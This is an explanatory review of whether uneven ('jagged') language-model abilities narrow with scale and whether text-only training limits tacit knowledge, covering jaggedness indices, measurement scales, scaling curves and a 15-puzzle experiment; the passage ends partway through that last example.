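# Whether uneven abilities in language models narrow with scale, and whether text-only training limits tacit knowledge

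## What do the two disputes claim?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Such models underlie chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their abilities are uneven in a way that people's are not. In the summer of 2025, The Indian Express reported that AI systems built by Google and OpenAI had correctly answered five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In February 2026, a one-line question spread across social media, asking whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, according to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

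The olympiad systems and the chat assistants were not necessarily the same models. Still, when Wunderlich (2026) asked each model the question once in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 42 answered "walk", including models from OpenAI and Google. However, 28.5% of 10,000 people also gave that answer.

Researchers disagree about whether the gaps in language models' abilities will shrink as developers build larger models, or as AI systems take over building their successors. They also disagree about whether a system that learns only from written text must lack what people know through practice and through their bodies.

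### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network sequences of text, and the network assigns each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of these systems, gives the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The words "deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program then calculates how to change the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. After a great many such adjustments on web pages, books and transcripts, the model writes fluently.

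Scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters that goes into training. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, and the company has not revealed the size of its more recent models. According to The Yale Review, designers have found that generated language improves dramatically as the model and its training text grow together. However, better prediction on average does not show which abilities improve or by how much.

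Post-training shapes what a pretrained model does. In one kind, workers pick the best of several responses, and the developer uses many such choices to train the model further. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI and former head of self-driving technology at Tesla, wrote that this had become the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that it leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations.

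A text-only model learns from written text, with no images, sound, touch or action. A multimodal model also learns from other data, such as images, audio or video. Most leading models of 2026 are multimodal, so their successes and failures do not directly test the claim about text-only training. If such a model correctly describes how a glass falls off a table, it may have learned this from pictures, and if it gets the description wrong, a total lack of pictures cannot be the reason.

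Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives an older example of the second point. The leading models of 2024 already accepted images and scored around 50% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions that a web search does not answer, yet they struggled to tell from a picture whether two lines crossed once or twice. Their visual training had not been enough to give them this skill, though developers have since replaced those models several times.

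### Where the vocabulary comes from

People knew before language models existed that tasks easy for humans can be hard to automate. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He restated it in *The Universal Robot* (1991), estimating that the average computer was roughly a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. He saw the same deficit in common-sense knowledge.

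His explanation, which he repeated in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), is that the brain is poorly suited to arithmetic. A person doing sums by hand uses tens of billions of neurons from the vision and motor systems to process about one digit a second. If the same brain were rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each performing 100 calculations a second, it would be a million times faster than the early computers. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it takes. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, added that the human skills hardest to reverse-engineer are the ones below conscious awareness, an idea that also appears in the dispute about text.

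The word "jagged" came later. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced it to a September 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They ran a randomised trial of how AI affects knowledge workers' productivity, and described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks that seem about as difficult but that it cannot yet do.

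Karpathy introduced "jagged intelligence" in a post of 25 July 2024 to describe how leading models could solve complex mathematical problems yet fail at what he called "very dumb problems". His examples in *Jagged Intelligence* included a wrong answer to which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, and a count of two r's in "barrier", which has three. The olympiad results a year later were examples of the strengths in the same profile. Mollick replied to the post with a link to the 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues were mapping tasks as workers encounter them, while Karpathy was describing the model. He contrasted it with the human brain, in which many abilities correlate and improve together from birth to adulthood.

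People's abilities are also uneven, so Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use a human population as the baseline in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They call a model smooth if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses matches the human one, and jagged to the extent that it differs. A weakness that most people share therefore doesn't count as jaggedness.

### The claim that gaps will narrow

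The claim in the first dispute is that weak abilities catch up with strong ones, and the profile of abilities moves closer to the human one, as developers train at larger scale or as AI systems do more of the work of making later AI systems. Toner describes three courses that the jagged frontier could take. The peaks could grow sharper, the whole frontier could move outward evenly, or the hollows could fill in. Only the last would support the claim, because under the other two models would improve but stay uneven.

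Toner's main example of someone who expects narrowing is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose *Situational Awareness* includes a chart of rising computing power with a second axis showing human equivalents. The chart places GPT-2 level with a preschooler, GPT-3 with an elementary schooler and GPT-4 with a smart high-schooler, and the line continues up to an automated AI researcher. Placing models on a single scale assumes that their abilities rise roughly together, which is the point in dispute. Another argument, which doesn't rely on such a scale, is that once AI systems can do AI research, they can be put to work on whatever AI is still bad at, closing the remaining gaps.

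Toner, of Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, grants that people who reason this way may be right. She suggests that AI may keep improving and also keep failing in ways that matter. She thinks this is compatible with AI surpassing people at most or all things in the long run, and with severe disruption in the short run. She objects to following a trend to its end point while ignoring the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

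No observation could refute the claim that gaps between a model's abilities will close eventually, but a claim about the next few generations of models can be tested. The test must distinguish the capability floor, which is the level a model reaches on its weakest ability, from the distance between its weakest and strongest abilities. The floor can rise past the human level while the distance grows, if the strong abilities rise faster. "Jaggedness" refers to the distance, but someone who asks whether AI can replace a worker cares mostly about the floor.

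### The claim that text leaves something out

The second dispute is about the claim that a model trained only on text must lack tacit and embodied knowledge, however much text it learns from. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they can do but do not state, or cannot fully state, in words. Embodied knowledge depends on having a body that senses and acts.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in a 2022 essay that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if the training lasted until the heat death of the universe. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued the opposite in a 2023 interview. He said that to predict the next word accurately, a network has to learn about the world that produced the words, including people and their motivations. The Yale Review,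 which reports both positions, agrees more with LeCun and Browning, arguing that people learn by intervening in the world and caring about the outcome. It also acknowledges that the large volume of language used in training captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds.

Toner gives a case that is harder to classify than riding a bicycle or kneading dough. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his apparatus, finds that they do not quite work, and builds others; on one visit she saw a takeaway container taped to the equipment. When he worked in Germany, a senior scientist with 40 or 50 years in laboratories could in principle have advised him over a video call. Giving such advice would count as a cognitive task by the common test of whether someone can do it remotely, but Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI system doing it well without the hands-on experience behind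 it. This is an intuition, and she offers no experiment to support it. Words and pictures can convey the scientist's advice, but they may not convey the experience that lets him give it.

The word "must" makes this a claim about every text-only model, so finding one that lacked some piece of practical knowledge would not prove it. Finding one that reliably displayed such knowledge, in a form it could not have copied from a written description, would count directly against it. The test also has to allow for the missing body, since a program without hands cannot knead dough whatever it has learned.

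### How the disputes connect, and how they come apart

If some knowledge is missing from text, and training stays with text, then more text leaves the gap in place. Elementary probability shows how strict the first condition is. Let A and B be two rival accounts of how hard to press when kneading dough, and let x₁ to xₙ be n independent pieces of writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A against B after reading all of them are:

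odds after = odds before × [P(x₁|A) / P(x₁|B)] × … × [P(xₙ|A) / P(xₙ|B)]

If every possible text is as likely under A as under B, each ratio equals 1 and the odds stay the same for any n. If A is true and what bakers write is even slightly more likely under A than under B, the ratios favour A on average, and an ideal reader with enough text can tell that A is true. Scale therefore helps if text holds a little of this information, but not if it holds none. The Indian Express makes the weaker claim, that the internet contains comparatively little information about what happens in the physical world. On that premise more text still helps, though perhaps too slowly to be useful in practice, and a real model may extract far less than an ideal reader would.

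The two disputes are separate because gaps in ability can have causes other than missing knowledge. The fact that a car must be at the car wash almost certainly appears in text. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, hidden among numbers and practical detail. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. That percentage does not estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had already failed. Their follow-up questions are more informative. In many cases where a model had identified the problem and complied anyway, it gave the relevant common-sense fact once the researchers removed the original framing of the task, which suggests that it had the knowledge but did not apply it. Li and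 colleagues' results are compatible with this. In the models whose probabilities they could inspect, the need for the car pushed the answer towards driving, but in most of them the short distance outweighed it.

Other proposed causes do not concern what text contains. In an April 2026 talk summarised in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy used the car wash as an example and linked the pattern to verifiability, because developers can reward correct answers automatically in mathematics and code but not in most of everyday life. Toner adds two more causes. One is whether the model can be given the information a task needs. A codebase can be pasted in, but a colleague of hers who manages grants has to know which guidance documents are out of date and whom to telephone. The other is whether somebody is actively trying to make the system fail.

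Even if LeCun and Browning are entirely right about language, the gaps in models' abilities could still close if developers add video, sound or the experience of robots to the training data. If they are wrong and everything that matters can be recovered from text, abilities could still stay uneven because rewards are easy to define in some fields and hard in others. Sutskever's views show that the two questions need separate answers. He thinks that predicting text teaches a network about the world, but in autumn 2025 he also said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a problem he called very fundamental.

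## How can unevenness be measured?

Which of two models is more uneven can depend on the measure, partly because people use "narrowing" for three different changes: a smaller spread of scores relative to humans, a higher capability floor, and a stronger correlation between abilities.

### Three meanings of narrowing

Spread and the floor (the level of the weakest ability) both describe a single model. Correlation is measured across a group of models, and it is high when models that do better at one task also tend to do better at others.

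Suppose a model scores 2 in mathematics and 0 in vision, in units where 0 is the human average, and its successor scores 4 and 1. The lower score has risen from 0 to 1, but the gap between the two scores has grown from 2 to 3. If the successor had instead scored 1 and 0, the gap would have shrunk to 1, but only because the model had become worse at mathematics.

Strong correlations between test scores don't show that models are becoming more even, because scores can be perfectly correlated while the gap between them stays the same. If three successive models score (1, −1), (2, 0) and (3, 1) on two tasks, the correlation is perfect but the gap remains 2. Scores can also be uncorrelated when the gaps are small. Four models that score (1, 1), (1, 1.1), (1.1, 1) and (1.1, 1.1) show no correlation, though none has a gap larger than 0.1.

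In real test scores, too, the average can rise without the abilities becoming more even. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored models on ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, with 100% representing a well-educated adult. GPT-4 averaged 27% and GPT-5 averaged 57%, but both scored 0 for storing long-term memories, so the lowest score did not change. The standard deviation of the ten scores, which measures their typical distance from the average, rose slightly, from about 27 points for GPT-4 to about 31 for GPT-5.

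Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average because it lets a great strength make up for a missing ability. He replaces it with a family of averages:

M_p = [(s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores on n abilities. When p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak scores count for more, and in the limit only the weakest counts. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. He considers the weakest score too crude to use alone because it ignores progress in the other abilities. It can also miss progress in the weakest ability itself, since two models can both score 0 on a test even if the newer one came closer to passing.

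### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a single number for spread. They first convert each of the model's scores into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in human standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

If human scores follow a bell curve, a model with z = 1 does better than about 84% of people. Morris and colleagues then clip the z-scores at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′ across N tasks:

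J = √[((z′₁ − m)² + … + (z′_N − m)²) / N], where m is the average of the z′ values

J runs from 0 to C. It is 0 when the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a model that is uniformly worse than people counts as perfectly smooth. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores.

Their worked example uses AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest for American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. The human average on AIME was 6.24 questions, with a standard deviation of 3.5. On ARC-AGI-1 it was 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 and 41%:

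- mathematics: (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99
- visual puzzles: (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02
- J = (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 = 1.50

Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%, which gives z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and J = 0.91. By this measure, the newer model is better on average and more even.

Morris and colleagues offer the calculation to illustrate the method, not as a finding about Gemini, and they do not endorse these two tests in particular. The tests also favoured narrowing from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already so close to full marks on AIME that its successor could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations there, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. A model with full marks on both tests would have J = 0.47, which reflects only the tests' maximum scores. Researchers call a test saturated when the best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models.

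### What clipping does

Clipping keeps a single task from dominating the index when a model is far above people at it, or when no human can do the task at all and the z-score may be infinite. But clipping can reverse a trend. Suppose a model's z-scores go from (5, 1) to (8, 2). Without clipping, the index rises from 2 to 3 because the strong ability has gained more than the weak one. With clipping at C = 3, the scores become (3, 1) and (3, 2), and the index falls from 1 to 0.5.

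Once an ability passes the limit, only changes in the weaker abilities can change the index. If every ability passes the limit, J is 0 however much the abilities differ. A forecast that AI will eventually surpass almost everyone at everything therefore implies that clipped jaggedness will disappear, even if the differences above the limit keep growing.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest setting it at the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which on a bell curve means a C of 2.3 or 3.1. That gives the limit a meaning but does not prevent the reversal. Whether the reversal matters depends on the purpose. An employer who wants ordinary bookkeeping done has little need to know whether a model's arithmetic score is 5 or 8 standard deviations, but someone watching for dangerous hacking skill needs to know about a difference that large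 in hacking. Publishing J with and without clipping would serve both.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), another group at Google DeepMind, propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* to test people and AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as attention, memory and social cognition. Instead of using standard deviations, they would record the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Percentages also have a ceiling. On a bell curve, the change from (5, 1) to (8, 2) leaves the strong ability at practically 100% and raises the weak one from 84% to 98%, so the gap again appears to close.

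### Tasks, people and tools

The choice of test can change how uneven the same abilities appear. Google DeepMind published scores for the two Gemini models on AIME, on a harder set of contest problems called MathArena Apex, and on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the ARC puzzles. Each row below compares mathematics with visual puzzles.

| Tests compared | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
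| AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-2 | 88.0% and 4.9% | 95.0% and 31.1% | falls from 83.1 to 63.9 points |
| MathArena Apex and ARC-AGI-2 | 0.5% and 4.9% | 23.4% and 31.1% | rises from 4.4 to 7.7 points |

Mathematics is far ahead but its lead is shrinking when measured with the easier test, whereas it is slightly behind and falling further behind when measured with the harder one. These scores are raw percentages with no human baseline, so they do not give values of J. Even with a baseline, researchers would still have to choose between the two mathematics tests.

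The choice of people matters as much. Students must qualify for AIME through an earlier contest, and Morris and colleagues describe the human baseline for mathematics as an expert one, but they use an average human baseline for the puzzles. Suppose the mathematics baseline were adults in general, and that they answered an average of 0.5 AIME questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (both figures are invented). Without clipping, J would then rise from 13.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model more jagged. With clipping at 3, J would still fall, from 2.01 to 1.26. In the unclipped version, any standard deviation below about 0.7 questions would turn narrowing into widening, because the less people differ at a task, the larger a model's gains are when measured in human standard deviations.

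Burnell and colleagues recommend using a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school as the benchmark, reasoning that real-world tasks draw on abilities people usually develop through formal education. Morris and colleagues consider average adults a natural choice but prefer experts for skills with economic or safety consequences, such as programming.

Tools change the profile because they help with some tasks more than others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% on AIME without tools and 100% when it could run code. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, search and code raised its score from 37.5% to 45.8%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports a similar rise for the next model, from 44.4% to 51.4%. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro's unaided AIME score with 100% in the worked example, and changing nothing else, raises J from 0.91 to 1.01.

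That calculation is unfair to the students, who did not have a computer. Morris and colleagues compare the model alone with unaided people, though they note that both normally use tools. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and the parts may not be separable. One drawback they see is that a history test no longer measures memory if the system can look up the answers. They argue that the human participants should at least have the same tools as the system.

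Random error adds to apparent unevenness whichever tasks and people researchers choose. A model that is equally good at everything will still get slightly different scores on different tests, and so have a J above 0. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning in language models, corrects for this with a measure called local jaggedness. The researchers fit a smooth trend to a model's strength across games with different characteristics, take what is left over for each game, and subtract the variance expected from sampling noise. If a model gets steadily weaker as some characteristic of the games increases, its scores vary widely but it has little local jaggedness, and a user could predict where it will do badly. Morris and colleagues' index does not separate predictable weaknesses from surprising ones.

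Researchers also use "jaggedness" to describe variation other than differences between tasks. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists cases where larger models did worse on certain tests, where more reasoning lowered accuracy, and where performance collapsed as problems became more complex. It describes the systematic study of such patterns as early-stage.

### Does capability have a scale at all?

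J depends on subtracting scores, which assumes that a difference of a given size represents the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability meets this assumption. He considers the available measures ordinal scales, which can rank models, rather than interval scales like degrees Celsius, on which every step is the same size. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

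Lewis breaks the inference into two steps, from the score to the ability that the test targets, and from that ability to what people care about. The order of scores can carry over even if the connections at both steps are loose, but the sizes of the gaps between scores carry over only if both connections are almost exact. A sprinter's time has a nearly exact connection to the sprinter's speed. Running speed also makes someone a better footballer, other things being equal, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to it.

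More elaborate statistics do not solve this problem. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index by assuming that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on the model's capability minus the test's difficulty. The curve determines how much capability a rise in score represents. On a test of standard steepness, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. Lewis points out that another curve fits Epoch's data about as well, though he concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. He is more concerned that the method assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every test, because without that assumption the data determine only how the models rank.

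Using a natural unit such as time doesn't help either. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long people take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Lewis cites 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If every minute were an equal step in capability, the upgrade would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined.

Lewis mainly criticizes claims about the pace of progress, but the objection applies even more strongly to claims about gaps between abilities, which require equal steps across abilities as well as within each one. Using human standard deviations only partly solves this problem. They give J a definite unit, but that unit measures how much people differ, which may be a lot at one task and hardly at all at another.

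In the worked example, the choice of scale determines whether the distance between mathematics and puzzles shrinks or grows. It still shrinks, from 2.36 to 1.85, if the raw percentages are converted to log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)], which is the scale implied by Epoch's curve, but it grows from about 7 to about 8 if we take the exponential of each z-score. An exponential scale is plausible, since Lewis finds that METR's time horizons are roughly exponential in the raw score on its tasks. Neither conversion changes the order of any two scores on the same test. A statement such as "jaggedness fell by 39%" (from 1.50 to 0.91) is therefore meaningful only for the scale chosen.

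Comparisons that rely only on the order of scores still hold if the scores are rescaled in a way that preserves their order. For example, a model that scores above the median person on a test still does afterward. Burnell and colleagues' percentages of people outperformed are also unaffected, as is the claim that the capability floor has risen, if it means that the model's weakest ability now beats a larger share of people. A smaller gap between two such percentages reflects how many people the model has overtaken, but doesn't measure how much ability it has gained.

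Some claims about gaps also hold regardless of the choice of scale. If two abilities are on a common human-based scale, and the weaker one rises towards the stronger while the stronger stays still, the gap narrows on every order-preserving version of that scale. In the Gemini example both rose, so whether the gap narrowed depends on the version. Lewis also grants that people can roughly rank the sizes of some differences without a proper scale. For instance, he is confident that the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. By the same reasoning, a very large change in a model's profile could be obvious on any sensible scale, though a modest fall in J would not be.

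Correlation between abilities is less vulnerable, because researchers can calculate it from rankings alone, but it still depends on the tests chosen. Lewis notes that adding many hard programming tests to a general index would favour models that program well, and that general scores for people look coherent partly because intelligence tests leave out specialised knowledge. He also regards the human profile as a default frame of reference and sees no special reason to call it even. He suggests that a scientist who was a bat would find human vision astonishing and human biosonar atrocious.

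Where possible, Lewis would replace questions about general capability with questions about specific outcomes, measured in their own units. For example, an employer who wants to know how much a model's weaknesses limit it in a particular job could record how many hours of human work remain after the model has done its part. This doesn't require a common scale for mathematics and vision.

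## Why would larger-scale training narrow or widen gaps?

As developers scale up training, a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but its scores on particular tasks do not all rise together. The gap between two scores can widen and then close, even if the difference in difficulty between the tasks stays the same.

### Smooth loss and S-shaped scores

The usual measure of prediction error is loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured loss in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. Loss was proportional to N^−0.083, where N is the number of parameters, so each tenfold increase in parameters reduced loss by about 17%. They left the largest of the seven models, which broke the trend, out of the fit.

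Scores on a single task more often follow an S-curve. They stay near the bottom while models are small, then climb steeply and level off. A simple version is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm of training compute, and m is the value of x at which the model gets half the marks. Suppose m is 2 for an easier task and 5 for a harder one.

| Log compute x | Easier task (m = 2) | Harder task (m = 5) | Gap |
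|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The harder task always needs 3 more units of log compute to reach the same score, and the log-odds of the two scores differ by 3 in every row. But the gap between the scores themselves widens from x = 0 to x = 3.5 and narrows from x = 3.5 to x = 7, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions about scale depending on which models they compared.

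The gap closes in this example because both curves end at full marks, but real curves may level off lower. If the harder task in the table could never exceed 0.6, the gap would settle near 0.4. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. S-curves fitted all six benchmarks well, but they differed in height. At 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the unit of training compute), the estimates were 83% for following instructions, 54% for hard competition mathematics and 42% for GPQA.

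*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives two possible explanations for the flat stretch at the start of an S-curve. One is an all-or-nothing scoring rule. If a problem has ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it solves the problem 35% of the time, and at 99% it solves it 90% of the time. The other is that the model changes abruptly, though even then, improvements that don't show up in the score can come first. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually built up useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task.

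A score near the bottom of the curve gives researchers little basis for predicting when performance will start to improve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models hints that raise their scores above the floor, so researchers can predict how larger models will do without hints. Average scores across tasks are easier to forecast. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a separate S-curve to each of 17 tasks and combines them, which gave a predicted overall score of 0.384 against an observed 0.387. For single tasks, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction as a challenge because tasks respond so differently to scale.

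### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues' 2023 paper offered an early explanation of why one task's curve starts later than another's. In their quantization model, a network's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, called quanta, and the network either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help to predict far more tokens than others, and training picks them up in that order. Suppose the chance that a token calls for the k-th most useful quantum is:

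p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

When a network has learned the first n quanta, its loss exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to n^−α. This is a smooth power law, even though the network learns each quantum all at once.

If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn any quantum, a quantum ten times further down the ranking takes 10^(α+1) times as much data. With α = 0.083, the exponent from Pythia, that is about 12 times as much. On a fixed list of tasks, every skill that appears in the data will eventually have enough examples, and the gaps will close. But if users keep bringing new kinds of task, some rarer skill will always remain unlearned.

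Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 random bits and a marker identifying the subtask. For each subtask, the network had to learn whether the sum of three specific bits was odd or even, without being told which three. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

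The Pythia models fit the theory less well. Loss on some tokens drops at one particular model size, but loss on most tokens drops at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta contribute to predicting those tokens, which reconciles the hypothesis with the results but also makes it harder to refute.

Frequency is probably not the only thing that determines the order in which models learn skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" account, in which finishing one skill triggers learning the next. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites studies in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and in which broad training supplied the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

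### How far scale makes up for rarity

Shared skills are a good reason to expect gaps to narrow. If many weak abilities depend on the same few skills, improving those skills improves all of them. For example, a model that already knows arithmetic and the layout of ordinary invoices needs few examples to learn a rare kind of invoice.

Rare facts are a harder case, because knowing one scholar's publications helps little with another's. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. For 16 of the models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this curve:

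quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·log P + b·log S + c)))

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and a, b and c are constants. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In simpler straight-line fits, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, and ten times as many published works raised it by about 0.08 across families. At those rates, making a model ten times larger would offset a topic being several hundred times rarer.

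Because size and frequency add in the formula, increasing a model's size raises the log-odds for common and rare topics by the same amount, as in the worked example. The raw gap between them therefore widens and then narrows as models grow. However, Smith and colleagues chose this form in advance, and they say only that their data are consistent with it. The number of works on a topic is also only a rough measure of how often a model saw any one reference.

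Studies of existing models still show a wide gap in accuracy between common and rare facts. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, were much less accurate for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which the same kind of gap remained in larger models. Rare facts form a long tail, meaning that each one is uncommon but there are many of them. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), includes specialist expertise and languages with little written material in this tail, and reports that gains from scale are mostly on frequent facts.

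Both sets of findings can be true, because a gap that will close at some larger scale may be near its widest in present models. But scale would not close a gap caused by information that never enters the training data.

### Gans's model of scattered knowledge

Unevenness can also persist when no subject is neglected. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) derives this from a simple mathematical model that places all tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number that varies randomly along the line. The answers to two tasks a distance d apart differ by a random amount with variance d, so even nearby tasks can have noticeably different answers.

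The AI knows the correct answers only at scattered points, which fall at random with an average of λ points per unit of length. For a task x between two neighbouring known points, a and b, its best guess comes from drawing a straight line between the two known answers. The expected squared error is:

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 4, it is 0.75 at one unit from either end and 1 in the middle. The average error over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

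Long gaps account for a larger share of users' time than of the total number of gaps. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on the longer one, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. When points are scattered randomly with density λ, the average gap has length 1/λ, but the gap a task falls in has average length 2/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ).

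In this model, scaling means raising λ. Doubling λ halves the average error and makes no task worse. The spans of the bridge shrink to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer one still makes up 80% of the distance. The standard deviation of the gap lengths remains equal to their mean as λ rises.

Relative unevenness therefore persists with scale, but the errors become more even in absolute terms, since doubling λ halves their standard deviation as well as their average. Serious failures also become much rarer, though some remain at any λ. If a user can tolerate errors up to the current average, Gans's formulas imply that 38% of tasks exceed this limit at first, 12% after λ doubles, and about 1% after it quadruples.

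The result depends heavily on the landscape being rough. Gans assumes that an answer can be inferred only from the nearest known points, so no general rule can determine the answers across a whole region. This excludes most of the transfer between tasks that the case for narrowing relies on. If the answers followed a simple formula, a few known points would be enough to determine all of them.

Gans also assumes that new points land at random, at the same rate everywhere. More generally, the average error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Random scattering gives a CV of 1. If developers aimed new data at the longest gaps until the points were evenly spaced, CV would fall to 0 and the error would halve with no increase in λ. Gans calls even spacing "regularity" and finds that it becomes more valuable, relative to further scaling,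 as λ grows. Real coverage could also be patchier than random, which would leave some regions hard even for very large models. His use of a single line matters less, because tasks also fall disproportionately in sparse areas when there are more dimensions.

### A network that fails the easiest puzzles

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small experiment in which it is possible to calculate what the training data lacked. Bhatia trained a network with the same basic design as the models behind ChatGPT, but only on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid until they are in order. Each training example gave a random starting board, followed by the moves that a solving program made.

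After training on a million solutions, the network reproduced the program's exact moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new boards and solved two more by another route. Yet it failed on a board one move from completion and on a finished board, where it only had to output the end-of-game symbol. In these cases it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

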